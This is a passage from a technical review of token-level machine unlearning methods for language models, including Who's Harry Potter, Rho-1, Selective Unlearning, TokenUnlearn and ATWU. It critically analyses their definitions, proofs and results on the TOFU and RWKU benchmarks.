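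They describe two ways the formula fails. In the first, extra training on the plot changes which friend the model predicts next. If the logit for "Ron" stays at 10 while the logit for "Hermione" rises from 9 to 11, the formula cuts "Hermione" to −1 and leaves "Ron" well ahead. In the second, the prompt contains a character's name, so the baseline is already almost certain of the continuation and further training hardly changes the prediction. Confidence scores have the same problem with well-memorised text. The extra training shows what the model still had to learn from the books, rather than what it had already learned from them.

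Eldan and Russinovich therefore also had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 names and expressions from the books with generic replacements, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts". They ran the baseline on the text with these replacements, used its predictions in place of $v_{\text{baseline}}$ in the formula, and took the top-scoring token at each position as a label. They then trained the model to produce these labels after the *original* text. In one passage, "Ron" received the label "her" and "wands" received "gaze". The method gives each token a new label rather than a weight, and where the label matches the original word, training changes little.

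Comparing models was less effective than replacing names. Used alone, the comparison reduced the model's familiarity with the books only modestly at any setting and had no effect on basic prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are". Replacing names alone could match the full method's forgetting, but it scored lower than the full method on general benchmarks. For example, accuracy on the commonsense test WinoGrande was 0.61, compared with about 0.66 for the full method.

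Eldan and Russinovich released the model and invited others to look for remaining knowledge of Harry Potter. Others soon found some. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, tried ten prompts. Two of the replies named Harry Potter, including one that explained "muggle" correctly but credited the books to Terry Pratchett. Shostack judged the claim of erasure too broad.

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, tested the model more thoroughly. It scored 77% below the original Llama 2 on Eldan and Russinovich's familiarity score, which GPT-4 assigns to the model's continuations, but slightly above the original on short trivia questions about the books. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activations could also recover the answers to easy questions as accurately as they could from the original. Lynch and colleagues suspect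 that the familiarity score overstates how well the method works, because a model needs terms specific to Harry Potter to score highly and the method trains it to avoid those terms. They also found lower familiarity with related subjects such as English mythology.

These tests measure the whole method, including its replacement labels, so they can't show whether the comparison found the right tokens. The comparison's weak results when used alone are more relevant, and they suggest looking for a model that has learned less of the forget data instead of one that has learned more.

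### Subtracting a reference model

The next step came from research on ordinary training. In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) wanted to train models only on useful tokens. They continued training a small model on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text and found that loss fell noticeably on only 26% of tokens. Another 51% had low loss from the start, and 11% had high loss throughout, probably because nothing in the text determines them.

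Their solution was to train a *reference model* on a smaller, carefully chosen collection and to score each token by its *excess loss*:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta(x_t) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{training model}}(x_t) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{reference}}(x_t)$$

Easy tokens have a low loss under both models, and unpredictable tokens have a high loss under both, so both kinds score close to zero. A high score means the reference model can predict a token that the training model can't yet. Lin and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model only on the 60% of tokens with the highest scores. It averaged 38.1% accuracy on nine mathematical tests, compared with 21.6% for a model trained on every token.

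Subtracting one model's predictions from another's solves the problem that entropy had with "however" in technical articles. The method also applies to unlearning, with the two models' roles reversed, so the targets are tokens that a model trained on the forget data predicts well and a model trained without it doesn't.

### Selective Unlearning's two assistants

Wan and colleagues cite *Rho-1* as the inspiration for their method, Selective Unlearning. They train two *assistant models* on different parts of the data and use them only to choose tokens. In the standard version, one assistant learns from all the data and the other from the retain set. A token becomes a target if

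$$\big|\,p_1(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - p_2(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\big| > \gamma$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two assistants' probabilities and $\gamma$ is a threshold. The forget loss then covers the selected tokens and their close neighbours.

For TOFU they use a strict threshold of 0.9, so the first assistant has to give the token a probability above 0.9 and the second has to give it less than 0.1. A token that the second assistant could partly guess won't qualify. This may exclude many answer words, because the retrained TOFU models of Koh and colleagues gave such words an average probability of about 0.4.

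Using the absolute value also selects tokens that training on the forget data made less likely. Gradient ascent would lower their probability further, moving it away from the retrained model's. Such tokens should be rare in the forget documents, since training on a text normally makes its words more likely.

An assistant doesn't have to be a neural network. Wan and colleagues also use *n-gram models*, which count short runs of words. Their TOFU version is a 3-gram model, which predicts a word from the two before it:

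$$p(c \mid a\,b) = \frac{\text{number of times } a\,b\,c \text{ occurs}}{\text{number of times } a\,b \text{ occurs}}$$

An n-gram model writes terrible prose, but here it only has to show how predictions differ with and without the forget data. Both assistants have the same gaps in grammar and general knowledge, so the resulting errors mostly cancel out. Training also consists of counting, so exactly retraining an n-gram model without the forget set takes almost no computation. The assistant for all of TOFU is about 20 megabytes. The neural assistants are copies of Mistral 7B, each fine-tuned for ten passes through its share of the data.

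The genre sentence shows which tokens plain counts would select. "Author Aysha" occurs only in the forget set and always continues with "Al-Hashim", so the surname has a probability of 1 under the first assistant and 0 under the second, and it becomes a target. "Love" comes after "genre of", which also occurs in answers about many other authors. If the data contain "genre of" 50 times and "Love" follows once, its probability is 0.02 under the first assistant, far too low to select. "Inspired" qualifies if "of Love" occurs nowhere else, and the loss on its neighbours then covers "Love" too. But if a retained author wrote a book called, say, *Songs of Love and War*, "of Love" would occur there as well, and the method could miss the genre altogether.

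Counting can also select words that carry no information. "Wrote" follows "Al-Hashim predominantly", a pair that appears only in the first assistant's training data, so the probability of "wrote" could also fall from 1 to 0. An n-gram model that falls back on shorter contexts would avoid this error, because "predominantly" alone already makes "wrote" likely. A large model has the same advantage, along with general knowledge from its original training. If a forget document mentions that Paris is in France, an n-gram assistant trained on a small retain set could give that fact a low probability, and the comparison could then wrongly select it for unlearning.

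### Selective Unlearning on TOFU

The fair baseline applies gradient ascent to every token and trains on the retain set in the same way. Wan and colleagues measure preservation on the 10% split with truth ratios, scored so that higher is better.

| Model | Retained authors | Real-world facts | Real authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Every token | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
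| Selected by n-gram assistants | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Selected by Mistral assistants | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Compared with uniform ascent, selection improves the score on the retained authors and lowers the other two. This result is mixed only if higher scores are always better. Uniform ascent raised the real-world score from 0.55 to 0.73, but unlearning invented authors is unlikely to have taught the model more about the world. If the aim is to leave the model as it was, the scores should stay close to the original ones, and both versions of selection are closer than uniform ascent in all three columns.

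The Mistral row has its own problem, however. Wan and colleagues tried several assistant pairs and thresholds, and for this row they replaced the standard pair with one assistant trained on all the data and one trained on the forget set alone. Since both were trained on the forget set, the rule reverses and selects tokens on which they differ by *less* than the threshold, again 0.9.

With probabilities, that condition excludes almost nothing. Both assistants start from the same general model, so they should agree on "of", and both have learned the forget answers, so they should agree on "Love" too. A gap of 0.9 would be very unusual for any token in a forget document. The selected set would be nearly the whole text, and something other than token selection must explain why the model did better than uniform ascent. Wan and colleagues mention raw scores as an option, which would make the rule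 more selective because raw scores can easily differ by more than 0.9. But their formula uses probabilities, so the n-gram row, with its gain from 0.39 to 0.44, is safer evidence for selection.

The threshold search may also have helped. Wan and colleagues compared thresholds by performance on the retain set, the same kind of performance they later report. Uniform ascent has no threshold to choose, so it could not benefit in this way.

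Forgetting looks complete by their measure, the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones, which fell from 0.39 to 0.01 for both kinds of assistant and to 0.00 for uniform ascent. But when asked for the full name of a forgotten author born in Taipei, the n-gram version produced a long row of the letter "s", and the Mistral version produced fragments of Cyrillic. A retrained model would have written a fluent sentence with the wrong name. So the spared words, such as "The author's full name is", disappeared along with the targets. The selection rule approximates the retrained model, but gradient ascent has no stopping point, and the resulting model behaves differently from a retrained one.

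### Hiding the nouns in the question

Two assistants mean two extra training runs. Wu and Zhou avoid these by changing the input instead of the model. Their method, TokenUnlearn, runs the same model twice on each question and answer, once normally and once with every noun in the question hidden. A grammatical parser finds the nouns. The score of an answer token is the change in its log-probability:

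$$\Delta_t = \big|\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p(x_t \mid \tilde{x}_{<t})\big|$$

where $\tilde{x}_{<t}$ is the preceding text with the nouns hidden. If the model needs to know whom the question is about in order to predict a token, $\Delta_t$ should be large.

Wu and Zhou then add entropy, in case the model learned a fact too weakly for hiding the nouns to make much difference. They rescale both quantities so that the lowest value in the answer becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and combine them:

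$$\phi_t = 0.7\,\bar{\Delta}_t + 0.3\,\bar{H}_t$$

The forget loss applies to the highest-scoring fifth of the tokens. During training, the method recomputes the scores from the current model, which requires one more pass over each example.

The genre sentence works as an illustration, with invented probabilities and on the assumption that these four words include the extremes of the answer.

| Word | Full question | Nouns hidden | $\Delta_t$ | Entropy | $\phi_t$ |
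|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aysha | 0.99 | 0.02 | 3.90 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| of | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Love | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Inspired | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The author's name gets the highest score, although it only repeats the question. The model can copy the name when the question is intact but has to guess it when the nouns are hidden. The prediction for "Love" changes much less, because the answer has already named Aysha Al-Hashim by that point, so the model can still see her name when it is hidden in the question. The highest-scoring fifth of twelve words is two or three, so "Love" may well be selected, but nearly all of its score comes from entropy.

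The method should do better on an answer that never repeats the name. If an answer refers to Carmen Montenegro only as "her", hiding the nouns in the question leaves nothing that identifies her, so the probability of "Waiter" should fall sharply. Wu and Zhou acknowledge that the quality of the scores depends on what they hide, and that pronouns and implicit references may cause problems.

They also argue that $\Delta_t$ tracks how far a token's gradient points in the directions that remove the target, which would connect the score to their signal-to-noise theorem. Their proof sketch assumes that tokens that depend on the hidden nouns are the ones whose gradients remove the knowledge. "Aysha" is a counterexample, because it depends on the question for a reason unrelated to memory.

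### TokenUnlearn on TOFU

Wu and Zhou unlearned the 10% split with several losses, applying each loss to all tokens and, separately, to selected tokens only. Each cell below gives the all-token result first and the selected-token result second. The two author columns show extraction strength, which should stay high for retained authors and fall for forgotten ones. Forgetting is again scored on the negative logarithmic scale, where a score below 1.3 passes.

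| Model and loss | Retained authors | Forgotten authors | Model utility | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5, gradient ascent | 0.20 → 0.28 | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.33 → 0.35 | 0.52 → 0.46 |
| Phi-1.5, NPO | 0.24 → 0.30 | 0.16 → 0.10 | 0.48 → 0.49 | 2.37 → 1.28 |
| Llama 2 7B, gradient ascent | 0.42 → 0.63 | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.56 → 0.33 |
| Llama 2 7B, NPO | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.21 → 0.08 | 0.60 → 0.61 | 1.49 → 0.46 |
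| Qwen 3 8B, gradient ascent | 0.45 → 0.66 | 0.17 → 0.12 | 0.57 → 0.63 | 0.86 → 0.05 |
| Qwen 3 8B, NPO | 0.49 → 0.64 | 0.17 → 0.11 | 0.56 → 0.58 | 0.75 → 0.06 |

Selection improves all 24 scores, a more consistent result than any of the confidence weights achieved. The gains are largest in the exact wording of the retained answers. Model utility improves much less, by 0.01 to 0.02 for NPO. On Phi-1.5, gradient ascent leaves utility far below the original 0.53 with or without selection.

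Wu and Zhou's forgetting scores are useful for little beyond comparing rows within this table, because the test was evidently easier to pass in their set-up. Llama 2 scored 7.0 before unlearning, whereas Yang and colleagues' result for the same model size and split corresponds to about 17. Plain gradient ascent also passed on all three models here, although it failed on all three that Koh and colleagues tested.

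It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from hiding the nouns. Wu and Zhou varied the share of entropy in the score from 10% to 60%, and extraction strength on the retained authors stayed between 0.65 and 0.69. They didn't report a run with entropy alone. If entropy alone were enough, as the illustration with "Love" suggests it sometimes might be, the second pass with hidden nouns would be unnecessary.

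### Hidden names and missing data

Wu and Zhou's score measures whether a token depends on the question, while the counterfactual definition concerns whether it depends on the training data. They describe the score as a comparison of predictions with and without access to the forget set, but both predictions come from a model trained on that set.

For example, hiding "capital" and "Australia" in the question "What is the capital of Australia?" makes "Canberra" very unlikely, so the token gets a high score. But a model retrained without this question would still know the answer from many other documents, so $d_t$ would be close to zero. The two measures agree better on TOFU, because everything the model knows about an invented author comes from the answers about that author. On real documents, hiding the nouns would mark public knowledge about a subject as readily as private facts. It would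 also mark the vicar's address, which the counterfactual definition leaves out, so in this respect the method is closer to a definition by meaning.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, give the most careful account of when a changed prompt can replace a changed model. They swap a person's name for someone else's instead of hiding it. Let $E$ stand for the facts about a person such as the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. A model that doesn't know these facts should predict the average over all the facts that could have been true:

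$$p(Y \mid do(X=x)) = \sum_e p(Y \mid X=x,\, E=e)\; p(E=e)$$

Here $X$ is the text so far, $Y$ is the next token, and $do$ means that someone sets the text by hand, so that the text gives no evidence about the facts. Liu and colleagues approximate one term of the sum by replacing the name in the text with another person's, recording the model's prediction, and changing any mention of the new name back to "Wattenbach". They repeat this with up to 20 names and average the results.

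The argument assumes that the facts influence the text in the expected direction and that knowledge about everything else stays fixed. "Wattenbach was born in" satisfies the first assumption, but in "Germany is the birth country of Wattenbach", the name comes last and explains why the sentence mentions Germany. The second assumption can fail in practice because other details can also identify the person. If the text still contains a birth year and a home town, a new name conflicts with them, so Liu and colleagues add an instruction to answer from the new person's facts. TokenUnlearn has no such instruction and leaves every word of the answer in place.

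Even under these assumptions, the average doesn't behave quite like a retrained model. Liu and colleagues trained models to imitate the average on TOFU's 10% split and found that using more names made the predictions flatter than a retrained model's, and that a single replacement name came closer. On real people, though, using more names helped because the model more often answered that it didn't know. Their reimplementation of Eldan and Russinovich's original method failed TOFU's test, but both of their own versions did better than every method they compared them with.

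That is evidence that replacing names works for producing new predictions to train on, but it doesn't show that hidden nouns can be used to pick the right tokens for a forget loss. Researchers could check this directly on TOFU, where retraining a model takes little compute. They would use the retrained model to compute $d_t$ for every answer token and see how well $\Delta_t$ reproduces the ranking. Wu and Zhou don't report this check.

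## Targets learned from conflict with the abilities to be kept

The comparisons in the previous section need a second model, or a second version of the question, to show which words come from the forget data. Yüce and colleagues get a similar signal from the unlearning run itself. If the retain loss restores a word, such as "of", that word is presumably needed outside the forget data.

They use this to define a target as a token that a model can suppress while staying close to its best possible performance on the retain set. In the genre sentence, "of" should fail this test because it appears often in answers about the retained authors. "Love Inspired" should pass because few other answers need it. The definition doesn't require anyone to decide what is sensitive or to train a model without the forget data.

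### Retain conflict

Let $R(\theta)$ be the total retain loss and $R^*$ its lowest possible value. The forget loss also needs a lowest value, $m$, which is the same for every token. The bounded loss $p^{\,b}\log p$ has one, $m = -1/(eb)$. Plain gradient ascent has none, so the definition doesn't work with it. The *retain conflict* of a set $A$ of forget tokens is

$$\kappa(A) = \min_{\theta}\Big[\big(R(\theta)-R^*\big) + \sum_{t\in A}\big(\ell_f(t)-m\big)\Big]$$

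The first term measures how far a model falls short of the best retain loss, and the sum measures how far it falls short of fully suppressing the tokens in $A$. The conflict is the smallest combined shortfall any model can achieve, so it is zero if some model has neither shortfall.

Every term in the brackets is nonnegative, so for any parameters, adding a token to $A$ can't lower the bracketed total. The minimum therefore can't fall either. The proof below uses no other property of $\kappa$.

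### The recovery theorem

Call the true set of target tokens $F$. Yüce and colleagues assume that $F$ and the general tokens are separated, in the sense that for some $\varepsilon \geq 0$ and $\delta > 0$

$$\kappa(F) \leq \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa(\{s\}) \geq \varepsilon + \delta \ \text{ for every general token } s$$

A company then jointly trains the model and chooses a mask that selects exactly $k$ tokens, where $k$ is at most the number of targets, to minimize the retain loss plus the forget loss on the selected tokens. The theorem is that the best solution selects only target tokens, and selects all of them if $k$ equals the number of targets.

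The proof starts from the lowest achievable loss for a given set $A$ of $k$ tokens, which is $R^* + km + \kappa(A)$. The first two terms are the same for every set of that size, so the best mask is the one with the least conflict. Any $k$ tokens from $F$ have a conflict of at most $\varepsilon$, because removing tokens can't increase conflict. Any set that includes a general token has a conflict of at least $\varepsilon+\delta$, because adding tokens can't reduce it. The best mask therefore contains no general tokens.

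The algebra is sound, but the theorem's usefulness depends on its assumption and its budget $k$. Some targets keep a weight of 0 if the budget is too small, and if it is too large, the mask has to include general tokens, a case the theorem doesn't cover. The company has to guess the budget, which Yüce and colleagues list as a limitation. But the budget applies to the forget set as a whole, so a long explanation can take up more of it than a one-word answer.

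### Could a model suppress a single "of"?

The assumption requires each general token alone to conflict more with the abilities to be kept than all the targets do together. If TOFU's 400 forget answers contain three target tokens each, suppressing one "of" would have to conflict more with those abilities than suppressing all 1,200 targets.

A model can always ignore the request to suppress "of" and stay at its best retain loss, so its shortfall is at most $-m = 1/(eb)$, or 0.37 when $b=1$. The assumption therefore requires the 1,200 targets to have a combined conflict below 0.37, an average of about 0.0003 each if they contribute equally. A very flexible model could meet this requirement. But a model that can forget 1,200 tokens with almost no increase in retain loss can probably also learn to avoid one "of" after "Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre". No retained answer contains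 those words, so the retain loss need not change, and the conflict of that "of" would be close to zero. The assumption thus requires a model that can easily forget the targets but cannot easily make other changes such as this one.

Theory gives some reason to expect that achieving the lowest loss on the retain set leaves a model's behaviour on the forget set largely open. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, study models with enough parameters to fit all their training data exactly. In such models, many different parameter settings achieve the lowest retain loss, including that of the original model, which still contains the forget data.

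Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, found something similar in experiments with image classifiers of different widths. In networks wide enough to fit at least 99.9% of their training images, unlearning mainly changed classifications close to the unlearned images. This is an advantage for unlearning in general, as they say, but it counts against the separation assumption, because a change that local could suppress a general token in one sentence without affecting the same word elsewhere. Image classifiers differ greatly from language models, though, so the result may not carry over.

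The best defence of the assumption is that real unlearning takes a hundred or so steps from a trained model rather than searching all possible models. Over such a short distance, lowering the probability of "of" in one sentence may well lower it in others. With SeUL, the model forgot many of the spared tokens along with the penalised ones, which suggests that this spillover is large. But the theorem is about the best of all possible models, so it motivates the method more than it explains the method's results. Yüce and colleagues say that the strict division into target and general tokens may hold only approximately.

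### The choice of retain set

Under this definition, the retain set determines what counts as a target. In the software licence with the private email address, suppressing "Permission is hereby granted" conflicts with a retain set that includes other software licences, so the phrase is kept. If the retain set consists of newspaper articles instead, the licence may be as easy to suppress as the address. A company that works from a small sample of its training data could mark much ordinary knowledge for removal just because it is missing from the sample.

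The retained examples most informative about conflict should be those whose internal representations lie closest to the forget set. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how much a model's answers changed after unlearning and found the largest losses on these examples. However, in *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), replacing closely related retain data with Wikipedia text lowered the score on related facts only slightly, from 0.584 to 0.564 with one retain loss and from 0.616 to 0.603 with another.

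Choosing only the few nearest examples doesn't work well either. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) selected retained examples from a pool of 200 by their similarity to the forget prompts. The nearest 40 gave the best overall result, because 10 or 20 covered too little and larger selections diluted the signal. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) likewise concludes that several kinds of related data work better than any single kind.

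None of these experiments measures which tokens a method selects, so the effect on retain conflict is an inference. The benchmarks also make the problem look easier than it is. *BLUR* (2025) points out that they keep forget and retain data well apart, and that methods that look effective can fail once the two overlap. If a private fact also appeared in a retained document, suppressing it would cause conflict, so the definition would leave it out of the targets, just as the comparison with a retrained model left out the vicar's address.

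### ATWU step by step

Computing $\kappa$ for every set of tokens is infeasible because each value requires training a model, so Yüce and colleagues learn the weights during unlearning. They call their method *Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning* (ATWU).

A small *scorer* gives each forget token a score $g_t$ between 0 and 1. It is a single linear function of the model's hidden state at that token, which is the vector of internal activations that represents the token in its context. To check that such a simple scorer could work, Yüce and colleagues first trained one directly on oracle labels. After about a fifth of one pass through the data, it separated targets from general tokens well.

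ATWU trains the scorer without labels. It minimizes

$$\alpha R(\theta) + \gamma\sum_t g_t\,p_t^{\,b g_t}\log p_t + \lambda_H\sum_t H(g_t) + \lambda_\rho\,(\bar g-\rho)^2$$

where $p_t$ is the model's confidence in token $t$, $\bar g$ is the average score, and $\alpha$, $\gamma$, $\lambda_H$ and $\lambda_\rho$ set the strength of each term. $H(g_t)$ is the entropy of the score itself, which is 0.69 at one half and zero at 0 or 1, so the third term favours definite decisions. The last term holds the average score near the budget $\rho$, the share of forget tokens that should be targets.

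A run goes as follows:

1. Every token starts with a score of one half, so the first updates push on all tokens equally.
2. With the scores fixed, the language model takes five training steps on the weighted forget loss and the retain loss.
3. With the language model fixed, the scorer adjusts its scores.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until training ends.

The retain loss doesn't contain the scores, so it affects step 3 only through changes already made to the model. The benefit of raising a token's score depends on the token's forget loss, which is near zero while the model gives the token a probability near 1. Once step 2 has partly lowered a target's probability, its forget loss is clearly negative and raising its score helps. Retain training keeps the probability of "of" near 1, so raising its score helps little.

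This explains why a scorer trained on the original model alone fails. That model has memorised the forget answers and is nearly certain of every word, so all the forget losses are similar. Yüce and colleagues also trained a scorer on a retrained model with the same objective, and it identified the words that carried the answer. That scorer was marking what a model without the forget data can't predict, which is close to the counterfactual definition in the previous section. ATWU seems to approximate that comparison as the unlearned model gradually takes the retrained model's place.

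Forget quality depends heavily on how often the scorer is adjusted. In an earlier version of the code, which scored about ten points lower than the final one, adjusting the scorer every five model steps gave a forget quality of 70.5, every ten steps gave 67.0, and every step gave only 31.3. Yüce and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which the scores change what the model learns, which in turn changes the hidden states that the scorer takes as input.

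Without the budget term, forget quality stayed between 49 and 52 whichever other penalties were on, compared with at least 65 when the term was included. The forget loss is never positive, so without a budget little pushes the scorer to lower any score.

A second proof connects this objective to the theorem by showing that, if $\lambda_H$ and $\lambda_\rho$ are large enough, every best solution has scores of exactly 0 or 1 and meets the budget exactly. For 10,000 forget tokens, a budget of one fifth and $b=7$, the value of $\lambda_\rho$ in the proof is over 40 billion, while Yüce and colleagues set it to 15. A much smaller value than the proof's might suffice, but the proof doesn't show that 15 does.

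### What the scorer seems to have learned

Yüce and colleagues tested a trained scorer on two TOFU-style questions about real people. It gave high scores to "Michael Phelps" and "swimming" in one answer, and to the names of the Obama family's dogs, "Bo" and "Sunny", in the other. They take this as a sign that what the scorer learned transfers beyond TOFU's invented authors.

But nobody had asked the model to forget Michael Phelps. The scorer appears to pick out the words that answer the question, whoever they are about, more than it measures what the model needs elsewhere. This doesn't strictly contradict the definition, because TOFU's retain set contains nothing about swimmers that suppressing "Phelps" would conflict with. Both approaches select the same words on TOFU, but they might not in a forget document that mixes a private address with useful public facts, and the two examples are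 too few to tell.

### The score in the exponent

In ATWU's forget loss, the score appears twice, once as an ordinary weight and once in the exponent. The recovery theorem covers only the first use. Yüce and colleagues say the score in the exponent gives tokens with uncertain scores a smoother and weaker update, which keeps training stable before the scorer has settled.

One can check this by computing the factor in front of $\log p$. The table uses $b=7$, their setting on TOFU.

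| Confidence | Score 1 | Score 0.5, ordinary exponent | Score 0.5, score in exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.044 |

An undecided token gets a smaller factor than a selected one at first, as it would with the ordinary exponent, but a larger one once confidence falls below about 0.82. Putting the score in the exponent weakens the saturation that slows forgetting of undecided tokens, so the model keeps forgetting them for longer.

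The results fit this reading better than the idea that the update is weaker. On the 1-billion-parameter model, moving the score into the exponent raised forget quality from 61.9 to 84.4, retain degradation from 3.4 to 6.3, and unlearning quality from 58.5 to 78.1.

The setting $b=7$ is puzzling because differentiating the whole bounded loss would then barely lower a selected token's probability, yet ATWU clearly removes the answers. Perhaps the code treats the saturation factor as a constant at each step, as Koh and colleagues do for WGA.

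### Results on TOFU and RWKU

Yüce and colleagues compared ATWU with other methods using Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU's 10% split and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 Mini on the ten people from RWKU. All scores come from the judge model.

| Method | TOFU: forget quality | TOFU: retain degradation | TOFU: unlearning quality | RWKU: forget quality | RWKU: retain degradation | RWKU: unlearning quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
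| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 39.7 | 17.3 | 22.4 | 81.9 | 36.7 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 48.0 | 5.0 | 43.0 | 47.6 | 39.1 | 8.5 |
| SimNPO | 69.3 | 6.5 | 62.8 | 51.8 | 29.7 | 22.1 |
| WGA | 66.8 | 4.8 | 62.1 | 78.0 | 26.1 | 51.9 |
| SatImp | 78.6 | 3.0 | 75.6 | 77.3 | 29.3 | 48.0 |
| RMU | 87.2 | 1.3 | 85.9 | – | – | – |
| JensUn | 98.0 | 9.6 | 88.3 | 85.4 | 36.1 | 49.3 |
| ATWU | 95.2 | 3.5 | 91.7 | 81.4 | 22.7 | 58.7 |

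SimNPO, from *Simplicity Prevails*, is a version of NPO that averages over the answer's length and needs no reference model. RMU, introduced with the WMDP benchmark, disrupts the model's internal activations on forget text without selecting tokens.

ATWU has the highest unlearning quality on both benchmarks. Yüce and colleagues call RMU the runner-up on TOFU, 5.8 points behind ATWU, although JensUn scores higher than RMU. There is good reason to discount JensUn, because its model had largely stopped writing usable text. A judge comparing its replies to everyday instructions with the original model's preferred JensUn's only 11% of the time, counting ties as half.

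ATWU passed the same checks. Its win rate against the original model was 58% on TOFU and 46% on RWKU, where 50% means equal quality. Accuracy on MMLU barely changed, going from 66.6% to 66.5% on TOFU and from 70.1% to 70.3% on RWKU. A score for varied wording, which drops when a model repeats itself, rose from 546 to 558 on TOFU and fell from 529 to 519 on RWKU.

RMU's result weakens the case for token selection, because RMU comes close to ATWU without selecting tokens and does less damage to the model's knowledge of the retained authors. The result also shows how much tuning matters. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* had found RMU weaker than several preference-based methods on TOFU, but in this comparison RMU beat all of them after a search over its settings, including which layer to disrupt. Yüce and colleagues ran such a search for every method, which makes their comparison fairer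 than most. However, each final figure comes from one run, so a gap of 5.8 points isn't decisive.

RWKU is the harder test because its forget set consists of paragraphs about famous people while its evaluation uses questions, so forgetting has to carry over from one format to the other. Compared with WGA, ATWU produces 3.4 points more forgetting and 3.4 points less damage. Even with ATWU, the model lost more than a fifth of its score on the related facts it should have kept.

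### Small forget sets

The advantage depends on having enough forget data. The table shows unlearning quality on all three TOFU splits. NPO derives from DPO, which uses paired answers. Here, DPO trains the model to prefer a replacement answer to the original.

| Model and split | ATWU | SatImp | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 1% | 29.5 | 31.1 | 40.7 | 72.2 |
| 1B, 5% | 45.0 | 36.3 | 36.9 | 34.2 |
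| 1B, 10% | 78.1 | 60.7 | 54.6 | 31.6 |
| 8B, 1% | 50.0 | 40.4 | 45.7 | 70.6 |
| 8B, 5% | 78.2 | 73.4 | 37.8 | 43.3 |
| 8B, 10% | 91.7 | 75.6 | 43.0 | 44.5 |

On the 1% split, DPO beats ATWU by more than 20 points at both model sizes, though DPO lowers the 8B model's win rate to 36%. The split has only 40 questions, so one answer can move the forget score by 2.5 points, which is too little to explain the gap.

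Yüce and colleagues blame the scorer's shortage of data, and the number of training steps supports this explanation. Each model step uses 32 forget answers, and a run makes ten passes through the forget set. On the 10% split, this gives about 125 steps and 25 adjustments of the scorer. On the 1% split, it gives about a dozen steps and only two or three adjustments. More passes, or a scorer from an earlier run, might help. The shortage matters in practice because a single person's deletion request is likely to be closer in size to the 1% split, which covers two authors, than to the 10% split.

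### Adding the scorer to other losses

The scorer can also work with forget losses that act on whole answers. For NPO, Yüce and colleagues multiply each token's log-probability under the current model by its score before adding them up, then rescale the total so that the average weight stays at 1. In DPO, they apply the scores only to the answer the model should forget, leaving the replacement answer alone. For SimNPO, they weight the tokens without rescaling. These are the results on RWKU, first without the scorer and then with it:

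| Forget loss | Forget quality | Retain degradation | Unlearning quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.3 → 19.6 | 17.0 → 13.2 | 0.0 → 6.4 |
| NPO | 47.6 → 53.8 | 39.1 → 34.9 | 8.5 → 18.9 |
| SimNPO | 51.8 → 61.5 | 29.7 → 23.8 | 22.1 → 37.8 |

With the scorer, unlearning quality rises by 6.4 to 15.7 points, and for all three losses the model both forgets more and keeps more of what it should. The smallest gain, for DPO, is understated because scores are floored at zero. Without the scorer, DPO did more damage than forgetting and would have scored −4.7, so the real improvement is about 11 points.

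However, the scorer doesn't make up for a weak loss. SimNPO with learned token scores reaches 37.8, while WGA without a scorer reaches 51.9 on the same ten people.

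## Span boundaries, masks or weights, and the treatment of unmarked tokens

Even with a perfect ranking of tokens, a method must still specify where each target begins and ends, how much weight the targets get, and whether to ignore the remaining tokens or keep training the model on them. Papers often cover these choices in a line or two, but the choices can matter more than the ranking. In a TOFU experiment by Zhou and colleagues, restricting the loss to marked words raised the model's utility after unlearning from 0.11 to 0.21. Changing the loss on both the marked and the unmarked words then raised it to 0.67.

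### Holes inside names and addresses

The later tokens of a name are often easy to predict from the first. After "Opt", a model can easily predict the rest of "Optometrist", so a score based on confidence or entropy marks the first token and leaves the others unmarked.

Some gaps in a marked span are harmless. Any model could finish "Optometrist", whether or not it had read about Carmen Montenegro's father, so the unmarked pieces reveal nothing. But a model may complete the part of an email address after the @ sign with near certainty only because it has memorised that address. A confidence score can't distinguish these cases. If it leaves the second half of the address unmarked, someone who knows the first half may still get the rest from the model. A comparison with a model that never saw the forget data should mark the second half of the address and skip the end of "Optometrist".

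SeUL fills a hole between selected tokens only if the hole is one token long. If an address has six tokens and the score selects the first, third and sixth, the rule adds the second but not the fourth or fifth. Wang and colleagues then join neighbouring tokens into spans, but this doesn't affect training, because the loss adds up the same log-probabilities however they are grouped.

Selective Unlearning uses a wider rule. Wan and colleagues apply the forget loss to a five-token window, with two tokens on each side of the selected one, because this helped remove the whole phrase in preliminary experiments. The window can reach the end of a name even if the score selects only one piece, but it also includes ordinary words. If the score selects "Al-Hashim" and "Inspired" in the genre sentence, the windows cover eight of the twelve words, including "wrote" and "of". In a longer document, selecting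 one token in ten could penalise half the text.

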